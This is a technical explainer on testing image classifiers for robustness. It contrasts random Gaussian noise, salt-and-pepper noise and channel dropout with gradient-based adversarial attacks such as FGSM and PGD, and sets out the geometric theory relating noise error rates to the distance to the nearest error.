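# Random noise and missing channels alongside gradient-based attacks in tests of model robustness

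## What noise tests and attack tests measure

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or the signals from a set of electrodes, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and training on labelled examples sets their internal numbers, called weights. Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy on clean examples held back from training. In use, however, cameras work in bad light, data links flip bits, sensors fail, and someone occasionally builds an input to fool the system. Robustness tests deliberately disturb the inputs and count the resulting errors.

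Testers disturb inputs in two main ways. They can use the model itself to search for the small change that does the most damage, which is called an adversarial attack. Or they can degrade the input at random, by adding grain, turning scattered pixels black or white, or blanking out a whole channel of the signal. Many evaluations do both and print the results in adjacent columns. For example, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers trained on little data, lists performance on clean images next to the mean over five corruptions, including Gaussian noise, at three strengths each, and the means over two attacks at four strengths each. The two kinds of test measure different properties of the model, often at very different sizes of disturbance, even though printing the results side by side suggests a direct comparison.

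### Volume and distance

Images in the widely used CIFAR-10 test set are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image is therefore 3,072 numbers, commonly scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and can be treated as a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation δ adds an amount to each number, which moves the point to x + δ.

The classifier gives some points in this space the wrong label. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the set of all such points the error set, E, and define both kinds of robustness from it. Let p stand for the distribution of ordinary images, and q for the distribution that results when a stated random process degrades them. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly degraded image lies outside the error set:

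Pr[x ∉ E], with x drawn from q.

Adversarial robustness starts from clean images and uses a distance. Let d(x, E) be the distance from x to the nearest point of the error set, and let ε be the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. Adversarial robustness is then

Pr[d(x, E) > ε], with x drawn from p,

which is the share of clean images that have no error anywhere within ε of them.

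Both formulas reduce to clean accuracy when there is no noise and the attack budget is zero. Otherwise, the noise formula measures the volume of errors around an input, weighting each region of errors by the share of the noise that lands in it. The attack formula depends on the distance to the nearest error, so one wrong point just inside the budget lowers the score as much as a million would.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Suppose a very thin sheet of errors passes close to every image in the test set. Random noise almost never lands in the sheet, so corruption robustness is nearly perfect, while adversarial robustness is zero. Now suppose a different model makes no errors within ε of any test image, but large regions of error begin a little farther out. Noise that typically reaches beyond ε then causes many errors, even though no attack with budget ε can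 succeed.

Real image classifiers can come fairly close to the first case. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested images with a known small adversarial perturbation, applying 2,000 random perturbations to each. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, fewer than 0.4% of the images were misclassified even once. When they were up to five times as long, the share was about 2.6% to 13.4%, depending on the classifier and the set of images.

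In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) make the same distinction, defining corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. Their formula for the worst case takes the minimum over perturbations outside the probability. Read literally, this applies one perturbation to the whole test set, whereas Ford and colleagues measure a separate distance for each image, and the usual attacks also treat each image separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness as the probability that the model's label stays the same under a small random change. This measure doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so a model that labels a cat as a dog gets a perfect score if it gives the same label under every draw of noise.

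Under both of the main definitions, testers assume that a disturbed picture keeps the label of the clean one, since nobody relabels millions of noisy pictures. This assumption is harmless for light noise but fails for heavy disturbances. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the limiting case, in which a change of up to 0.5 in each value can turn any image solid grey and no classifier can do better than guess.

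Researchers commonly measure the distance d with one of three norms. The L0 norm of a perturbation is the number of values it changes. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ budget of 8/255, which is common for small colour images, lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit file. The choice of norm depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for inputs made of yes-or-no features, where "a slightly larger value" has no meaning.

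Some evaluations report the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error instead of the share of images that survive a fixed budget. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) define a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error in *Foolbox*, which describes a widely used software package for attacks. They add that finding the true smallest perturbation is close to impossible in practice. When an attack finds an error at some distance, the nearest error is at that distance or closer. When it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The reported adversarial robustness is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A noise test doesn't depend on a search. Its result is an ordinary sample average, which can be above or below the true probability and tends to get closer to it with more draws.

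### How gradient-based attacks search

Training a neural network requires a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of input x. Developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the slope of the loss along each weight, and adjust the weights to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, with one slope for each of the 3,072 values. It then changes the input to raise the loss.

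The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only whether each component is positive or negative. Each input value increases or decreases by the full ε, whichever raises the loss.

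The reasoning behind the sign comes from linear models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the input values. If an attacker may change each of n values by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With weights of average magnitude m, the score then changes by εmn, because the small changes all push it in the same direction. For n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this is about 96m, as much as if a single input of average weight had moved by 96 times its full range. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise with zero mean has an expected effect of zero on the score, because pushes in opposite directions cancel on average.

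Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they behave linearly enough for the same step to work, and it did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, with inputs rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1.

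Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. In its L∞ form the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is a step size smaller than the budget and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the clean image. At each step it computes a fresh gradient at the current point and moves every value by α. It then checks each value against the original and moves any that has strayed by more than ε back to the limit. A last clip keeps the picture between 0 and 1.

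Step size and step count determine how much of the allowed region the search can reach. *CCAR* (2026), a paper on training that resists wrong labels, uses 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Each value can move up to 40/255 in total, which is 2.5 times the width of the allowed region (16/255). The ZACH-ViT evaluation uses 10 steps, each a quarter of the budget, so each value can move up to 1.25 times the width of the region.

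PGD may not find the worst point in the region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but allowed that such attacks might miss isolated points with higher loss.

### Searching without gradients, and not searching

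Some attacks do not use the model's gradients. Rauber and colleagues classify them by which of the model's outputs they use. Score-based attacks use its output probabilities, for instance by changing the input slightly, measuring how the probability of the correct label changes, and estimating a slope from the difference. Decision-based (or hard-label) attacks use only the final label. The best known of these, the Boundary Attack, moves along the border of the error set in random steps, keeping only those that help the search. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds errors as close as those found by the best gradient-based attacks, but with many more queries to the model; attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000. Evaluators run them partly to detect gradient masking, a property of some models that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though errors remain nearby.

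The Boundary Attack takes random steps, but it is still a search because it uses the model's outputs to decide which steps to keep. In a noise baseline, the tester draws a perturbation from a distribution fixed in advance, applies it and records whether the model was right. The perturbation therefore doesn't depend on which model is being tested.

A noise test can easily become an attack test. Drawing 10,000 noise samples for an image and counting the share that cause errors gives a noise baseline. If the tester instead counts the image as broken as soon as one sample causes an error, the same samples become a crude gradient-free attack, because the tester now uses the model's output to select the perturbation. A single-pixel attack in the Foolbox package tries every pixel in turn, setting one at a time to black or white, so its images could pass for very light salt-and-pepper noise.

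Published work often blurs the distinction. The Foolbox package lists Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise among its decision-based attacks. This is partly justified because the software varies the strength of the noise to find the weakest setting that causes an error, so the size of the perturbation depends on the model, although its direction does not. Other cases are mistakes. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes a "basic white box attack" that adds "carefully crafted random Gaussian noise". A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, but random noise is neither crafted nor based on any such knowledge.

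Calling random noise an attack is misleading when a table reports that a model withstood "three attacks" and one of them was noise. Correct outputs under random noise provide little evidence about the smallest change to the input that would cause an error.

### Three noise models

**Gaussian noise** adds an independent, normally distributed amount to every value:

x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + σzᵢ), with each zᵢ drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1.

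The severity is σ, the standard deviation of the added noise. The procedure draws 3,072 random numbers, multiplies them by σ, adds them to the picture and clips the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. In scikit-image, a common Python library for image processing, the noise function in *skimage.util* clips unless the user turns clipping off, and its default variance of 0.01 corresponds to σ = 0.1.

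Clipping makes the actual size of the noise depend on the image. At σ = 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 almost never reaches a limit, because that would take a draw of five standard deviations. A black value is already at the lower limit, so clipping removes every negative draw. On an all-black image, the clipped noise has only about 70% of its nominal length.

The strength of the noise at a given σ also depends on the scale of the pixel values. *CCAR* adds its Gaussian noise to "normalized" images, which usually means that the software has subtracted a mean and divided by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a plausible value for colour photographs, σ = 0.1 on the normalised scale is only 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, gives noise levels up to σ =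 3 on the scale from 0 to 1 and describes σ = 1 as clearly visible grain. On that scale, σ = 1 would turn about 62% of mid-grey values fully black or white. The description suggests milder noise, and without the code it is hard to know which was used in the tests.

**Salt-and-pepper noise**, or impulse noise, leaves most of the picture alone and destroys the rest. With severity ρ, the fraction to replace,

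x′ᵢ = 0 with probability ρ/2, 1 with probability ρ/2, and xᵢ otherwise.

The procedure draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each position. The position turns black if the number is below ρ/2, turns white if it is between ρ/2 and ρ, and stays unchanged if it is above ρ. The new values need no clipping because they are the limits of the allowed range.

Implementations differ on whether a position is a whole pixel or a single channel value. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper*, part of a library for altering training images, applies one random mask to all colour channels, so the specks are black and white. The *Clustering and Token Denoising* paper also replaces whole pixels. Engee's *Salt and Pepper*, a function in an engineering software package, treats every channel of every pixel separately, so the specks are coloured. At ρ = 10% on a 32×32 picture, both versions replace about 307 of the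 3,072 values, but replacing whole pixels changes about 102 pixels, while replacing single values changes about 277, more than a quarter of the picture. The two versions could therefore have quite different effects on a model that looks at small neighbourhoods of pixels, even though the stated rate is the same.

Noise rates also have to be interpreted relative to image size. The software package YAMLE contains code adapted from ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of corrupted images, with five severity levels for impulse noise. The levels range from 1% to 7% for images up to 32 pixels wide and from 3% to 27% for images 65 pixels or wider. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a test with 10% impulse noise exceeds the highest level for their size.

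**Channel dropout** removes a whole channel at test time. If the tester removes channel c,

x′ᵢ = f for every value i in channel c, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ elsewhere,

where f is the fill value. The version in Albumentations' *ChannelDropout* works out how many channels to remove from a chosen fraction, picks that many at random without repetition, overwrites them and leaves the others untouched, always keeping at least one. The user can fill with 0, with another constant, or with the channel's own average over the picture. Zero is the default. It is also a strong choice, because in an image a zero carries information: it means no light at all in that colour. Filling with the average removes the detail in a channel and keeps its overall brightness, which a truly dead sensor would not supply.

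Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and channel dropout each roughly represent a physical fault. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, Gaussian noise represents the grain in pictures taken in low light, and salt-and-pepper noise represents bit errors. Albumentations offers channel dropout as a model of missing spectral bands and unavailable sensors.

### How large the disturbances are

The three tests express strength in different units (σ, a percentage and a number of channels), so a worked example helps to compare them. The example uses a 32×32 colour image in which all 3,072 values are 0.5, a uniform mid-grey. Each disturbance is measured before clipping.

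Gaussian noise has a typical L2 length of σ√n. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072 this gives 5.54, the figure that Ford and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. The length varies little between draws, and nearly all samples fall between 5.3 and 5.8. Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the values changes about 307 of them by 0.5 each, which gives a length of √(307.2 × 0.25), or 8.76. Zeroing one channel changes 1,024 values by 0.5, which gives a length of exactly 16. An attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 is far smaller. Its L2 length is greatest when every value changes by the full 8/255, which gives (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74.

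| Disturbance of a mid-grey image | Values changed (L0) | Length (L2) | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the L∞ region of radius 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 3,072 | 5.54 | about 0.37 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 4% of values | about 123 | 5.54 | 0.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 10% of values | about 307 | 8.76 | 0.5 |
| One channel filled with 0 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.5 |
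| One channel filled with 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the Gaussian noise is more than three times as long as the longest perturbation the attacker can use, and the change from losing a channel is more than nine times as long. If a model gets 60% right under the noise and 40% under the attack, the difference between the scores doesn't show how much of the damage came from the attacker's choice of direction, because the two disturbances also differ greatly in size.

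Perturbations that match in one norm can differ in others. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 has the same typical L2 length, 1.74, as the corner perturbation, which changes every value by 8/255. But the largest single change in the noise is usually around 0.12, nearly four times the attacker's limit. Setting 12 of the 3,072 values to black or white also gives a length of about 1.7. All three perturbations therefore need about the same L2 budget, but only the corner perturbation fits within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

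Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise can at least be matched in size. On a mid-grey image, the average squared change per value is σ² for Gaussian noise and ρ/4 for salt-and-pepper noise, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to a rate of 4%. Evaluators do not always match them. *HOLE* (2025), a paper on interpreting neural networks, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.1 and with 10% salt-and-pepper noise. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 89.5% to 63.0% under Gaussian noise and to 10.0%, the level of blind guessing, under salt-and-pepper noise. A vision transformer, a newer design, scored 91.5% under Gaussian noise and 62.0% under salt-and-pepper noise. The paper ranks salt-and-pepper noise as the most harmful type for the transformer and among the two worst for the ResNet. That ranking may well be right, but the salt-and-pepper noise was also larger, by a factor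 of about 1.6 in length on mid-grey, and the experiment does not separate the effect of noise type from that of size.

Mid-grey is also the image on which salt-and-pepper noise is smallest, since 0.5 is equally far from both limits. On an all-black picture, half of the replacements change nothing and the other half change a value by 1, so the typical length at a rate of 10% rises from 8.76 to 12.4. The typical length of clipped Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 instead falls from 5.54 to 3.9. Zeroing a channel has no effect on a black picture but produces a change of length 32 on a white one. Filling the lost channel with 0.5 leaves a mid-grey image unchanged, as the last row of the table shows, so a robustness score for channel dropout means little without the fill value.

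### Two meanings of "structured"

Papers that compare noise with attacks often call one of them structured, but they use the word in different ways. *First line of defense* (2024), which proposes a more robust first layer for neural networks, calls adversarial noise structured because it is optimised to exploit the model's weaknesses, and calls all random noise unstructured. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which borrows from neuroscience, uses "structured" for random noise with correlated values, meaning that some tend to rise and fall together, and "unstructured" for random noise in which each value varies independently.

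A perturbation can be optimised, structured, both or neither. It is optimised if a person or program used the model to choose it. Structured noise is random noise with correlations across pixels, frequencies or channels. FGSM and PGD produce optimised perturbations, while independent Gaussian noise is neither optimised nor structured. Channel dropout is structured because it removes 1,024 values together. Salt-and-pepper noise that hits whole pixels is also slightly structured, because one random draw affects all three colour values of a pixel.

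Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, use "structured" for attacks whose constraints shape the pattern of the perturbation, so their examples are both optimised and patterned. *Neural Variability* fits the correlations of its random noise to a collection of adversarial perturbations. The noise generator in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) is the hardest to classify. It is a small network that learns to produce noise on which the classifier fails. One version treats every pixel separately, and another correlates the noise over patches of 3×3 pixels, so only the second is structured across pixels. Each sample is a random draw, but the distribution was learned using the classifier. Neither version is a noise baseline, because a different classifier would have led to different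 noise.

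## Theory: how far random noise and attacks must go to cause an error

The distance from an image to the nearest error and the volume of errors around it are separate properties of a model. Theory connects them by assuming a shape for the set of errors, usually that near the image, errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary. Under this assumption, random noise must be larger than the smallest attack to cause an error, by a factor that depends mainly on the number of input values.

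### A flat boundary

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The points with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is flat. Take an image x that has a positive score and the correct label. The shortest way to an error runs straight at the boundary, in the direction opposite to w, and its length is

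r = f(x) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. A gradient-based attack with an L2 budget finds this route in one step, because the gradient of the score is w everywhere.

Now replace the attacker's direction with a random direction v of length 1. Moving a distance t along v changes the score by t(w·v), so the path meets the boundary at

|t| = f(x) / |w·v| = r / |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between v and w. A negative t means that the boundary lies the opposite way. Let d be the number of input values. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each square averages 1/d. The same is true for any other set of perpendicular axes, including one with an axis along w, so cos²θ also averages 1/d. A typical |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, and a random direction needs a length of about √d · r. The factor √d is 55 for the 3,072 values of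 a CIFAR-10 image. It is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The length needed to reach the boundary varies a good deal around this figure, depending on the direction. In high dimensions √d · cos θ is very nearly a standard normal variable, so the length is more than about 1.5√d · r for half of all random directions, and between 0.5 and 16 times √d · r for the middle 90%. It is enormous for the few directions that run almost parallel to the boundary.

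A noise test usually fixes the length of the noise and counts errors. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves the √d scaling for this kind of test. The noise is drawn uniformly from a sphere, and the paper bounds the largest radius at which no more than a share ε of the draws change the label. For a linear classifier and ε below 1/12, this radius lies between √d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε) times the average distance to the boundary. With ε = 1%, the range is 0.31√d to 1.07√d times that distance, and the normal approximation gives 0.43√d.

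One illustration uses square images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in vertical-line images and darker by a in horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right without using the direction of the line. If a = 0.1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, the smallest change that causes an error has length 0.1 for images of any size. But at 50 by 50 pixels, random noise must be at least 15 times that length to change 1% of the labels.

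A similar contrast appears in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. For linear regression on normally distributed inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the performance lost by tolerating all but a fixed small share of random perturbations shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, but the gap between adversarial and ordinary performance does not.

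### A worst case within a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between random noise and a full attack, which they call semi-random noise. A computer draws m random directions, and an attacker then looks for the shortest error that combinations of those directions can reach. If the boundary is flat, the attacker's best choice is the part of w that lies in this m-dimensional subspace. The squared length of that part averages m/d of the whole, by the same argument as before, so the shortest error has a length of about

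√(d/m) · r.

Setting m = 1 gives the √d law, and setting m = d gives the unrestricted attack. Because of the square root, having even a few dimensions to choose from helps the attacker a lot. With 1% of the dimensions (31 on CIFAR-10), the attacker needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest one, compared with 55 times for a single random direction.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the proof needs a limit on the curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, and they use the smaller of the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, and a flat boundary has κ = 0. The law holds for a network, up to constants, if

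κ · r ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) · (m/d),

where ζ₂ is a number that depends on m and on the desired confidence and is close to 1 when m is large.

A rough calculation explains the form of this condition. A perturbation of length √(d/m) · r runs mostly along the boundary. At a distance s in that direction, a boundary with curvature κ has bent away from its tangent plane by about κs²/2, which is about κr²d/(2m) for this perturbation. When ζ₂ is near 1, the condition keeps this bend below a tenth of r. For m = d/100, the radius of curvature must then be at least 500 times the distance to the nearest error.

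For a single random direction (m = 1), the condition is extreme. ζ₂ is about 1,090 for a guarantee that holds with 80% probability between two classes, so on CIFAR-10 the radius of curvature would have to be about 17 million times r. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d law may well hold for boundaries that curve much more. But the theorem alone gives little reason to expect the law to hold for a real network.

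The evidence from real networks is for larger subspaces. For 1,000 images per network, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, first in the whole space and then in a random subspace. They divided the second length by the first, and then by √(d/m). The result would be 1 if the law were exact.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
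|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

All four are convolutional networks. LeNet is a small early design, and the two VGG networks are much larger. The averages stay between 1.00 and 1.10, although results for single images vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for MNIST in the last column. Even a flat boundary would give an average slightly above 1 in small subspaces, about 1.11 for the 8 dimensions of MNIST's last column and 1.02 for the 31 of CIFAR-10's. The measurements stop at m = d/100, so they don't cover the case of one random direction (m = 1). An average over single directions would also be unstable, because a few directions run nearly parallel to the boundary.

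The subspace can also be built from recognizable shapes. Fawzi and colleagues used copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes to build one with about 1 dimension for every 228 in the image. The best combination of these words changed the predicted label of a photograph without visibly changing the picture.

### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise gives the relation a simpler form. If every value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise moves the image towards or away from a flat boundary by a normally distributed amount whose standard deviation is also σ. The number of dimensions has no effect on this amount, because it affects only how much of the noise goes sideways. The noisy image is an error if it moves more than r towards the boundary, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard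 normal variable is below z. Turning this around gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use to predict the distance to the nearest error:

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise that revealed it has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times as much. Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly. A rate of one in a million still puts an error at 0.48, and a rate of one in a billion puts one at 0.60. Ford and colleagues note that even under very strong noise, with σ = 0.6, a model would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to have no error within a distance of 5. (Certificates of robustness computed from noise samples rest on a related formula.)

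Ford and colleagues then tested how well the formula describes neural networks. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error. The formula predicts that this error is 2.33σ from the image. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks with Gaussian data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The medians for most groups of 50 images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

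PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than the measured ones. The attack's budget was 1, so the plot cuts off distances at 1, which mainly affects the more robust networks.

The individual images that Ford and colleagues show match the predictions less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were labelled "frog", and PGD found a frog error at distance 0.159. They print a predicted distance of 0.081, but their formula gives 0.115 for that rate, and 0.081 would correspond to a rate of 2.1%. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle". The predicted distance was 0.246, and PGD found a poodle error at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an "indri" error at 0.024. If the indri region were also a half-space, 38% of the noisy copies would land in it.

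Another CIFAR-10 image shows why random noise can help estimate the distance to the nearest error. At σ = 0.05, about 1.7% of its noisy copies were errors. For that error rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Each random error was about 2.8 away from the clean image, but when Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of them, the average was still an error and was only 0.33 away. The parts of the noise that run along the boundary differ from draw to draw and mostly cancel, leaving the push towards the boundary that all the errors share. This does not explain every error. For some images, PGD and random noise produce different wrong labels, and in a two-dimensional slice through the clean image and two random errors, the boundary does not appear to come near the clean image.

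### What holds for any error set

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Take all the noisy copies of an image at some σ, and suppose that a share μ of them, less than half, lie in the error set E. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side is the same as in the half-space formula, so a half-space reaches the limit exactly. No other shape of error set with the same error rate in noise puts the typical noisy copy farther from an error. More generally, the share of noisy copies within a distance ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.4.

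The inequality bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, but not from the clean image. For example, suppose a classifier on 3,072 values is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and causes an error in the roughly 1% of draws that are longer than 5.71. Half of the noisy copies are within about 0.16 of an error, which satisfies the inequality. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance that the half-space formula predicts. The claim that errors in noise imply adversarial examples near clean images therefore depends on the boundaries being roughly flat, as Ford and colleagues observed.

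Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance. All five of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were already near the largest distance that the inequality allows for their error rates. Such a network can therefore become much more robust to small perturbations of noisy images only by making fewer errors in the noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced those errors, while an adversarially trained MNIST model was an exception.

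The inequality puts no limit on a classifier that makes no errors in noise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits that apply even to such a classifier. Suppose two classes are equally common, and images of one are paired with images of the other. If the attack budget is large enough to turn one member of a pair into the other, any classifier must fail on at least one of the two. If a share s of the images can be paired in this way, every classifier has an error rate under attack of at least s/2. This limit depends on how close together the classes lie, and a noise test on a particular model gives no information about it.

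### Noise with structure

The results so far assume noise that treats all directions alike. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended them to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, the table that records how strongly each value varies and how each pair of values varies together. They scale Σ so that the noise has a typical length of about 1 and ask how much to magnify it before it causes errors. Compared with the shortest attack, the required magnification is of the order of

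‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖,

where √Σ is the matrix that turns independent noise into noise with covariance Σ. The denominator measures how much the noise varies along w. If the noise is independent with equal variance everywhere, Σ is the identity matrix divided by d, and the factor is √d again.

Suppose a tester confines the noise to 100 dimensions of a 224×224 colour image and spreads it evenly over them. If those dimensions contain the gradient, w receives 1/100 of the variance, and the factor is √100 = 10. If they are perpendicular to the gradient, the factor is infinite, because noise of any strength moves parallel to the flat boundary and never crosses it. If the 100 dimensions are random, they contain only about 100/d of w's squared length. This cancels the gain from concentrating the noise, so the factor is about 388, as for independent noise.

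| Perturbation of a 224×224 colour image | Length relative to the shortest attack |
|---|---|
| Worst case among all directions | 1 |
| Noise in 100 dimensions that contain the gradient | 10 |
| Worst case in 100 random dimensions | about 39 |
| Noise in 100 random dimensions | about 388 |
| Independent noise in all 150,528 dimensions | 388 |
| Noise in 100 dimensions perpendicular to the gradient | no length is enough |

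At the lengths in the table, about 16% of noise draws cross the boundary. Correlation therefore makes noise more harmful only if it points the noise in directions the model is sensitive to, and it can also make noise harmless.

For networks, Franceschi and colleagues replace w with the gradient at the boundary point nearest to the image. They require the boundary around that point to stay between two parallel planes, out to at least the length of the noise. In a test on 30,000 ImageNet images, they added noise only to nearly white pixels. They predicted that the noise needed to cause an error in VGG-19 would be between 0.5√d and 2√d times as long as the shortest attack. Most images fell in this range, but images with many white pixels could need longer noise. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not random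 with respect to the boundary, although the prediction assumed they were.

They also model sparse noise, such as salt-and-pepper noise, by drawing uniformly from all perturbations whose L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) is below a limit. Most values in such a draw change very little and a few change a lot. The shortest L1 attack changes only the value whose weight is largest in absolute size. To cause an error, the noise needs an L1 norm larger than this attack's by a factor of the order of d · ‖w‖∞ / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖∞ is the absolute size of that largest weight. If w points in a random direction, this factor approaches √(2d ln d), or about 220 for CIFAR-10.

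That figure is larger than 55 because of the norm used to measure it. Any noise that is independent across values, with zero mean and equal variance, typically changes a linear score as much as Gaussian noise of the same L2 length. Sparseness alone does not make noise more or less harmful to a linear model whose weight is spread over many values.

Franceschi and colleagues tested predictions for a range of norms on a linear MNIST classifier and on VGG-19, using one constant fitted on the linear classifier, and the predictions were accurate for both. They also predicted how coarsely an image's brightness values can be rounded before VGG-19 changes its label. Most ImageNet images kept their label with only 3 bits per value.

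Real salt-and-pepper noise lowers contrast as well as adding random specks, and the L1 model leaves this out. A replaced value becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average change at a noise rate ρ is ρ(0.5 − xᵢ), which lowers bright values and raises dark ones. The random part of the effect on a linear score mostly cancels across pixels, but the loss of contrast is the same in every draw, and its effect depends on how the weights align with the image.

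### A lost channel

For a channel filled with zeros, this fixed part is the whole effect. Once the tester has chosen channel c, nothing about the perturbation is random: every value xᵢ in the channel changes by −xᵢ. The score of a linear model changes by

−Σ wᵢxᵢ, summed over the values i in channel c.

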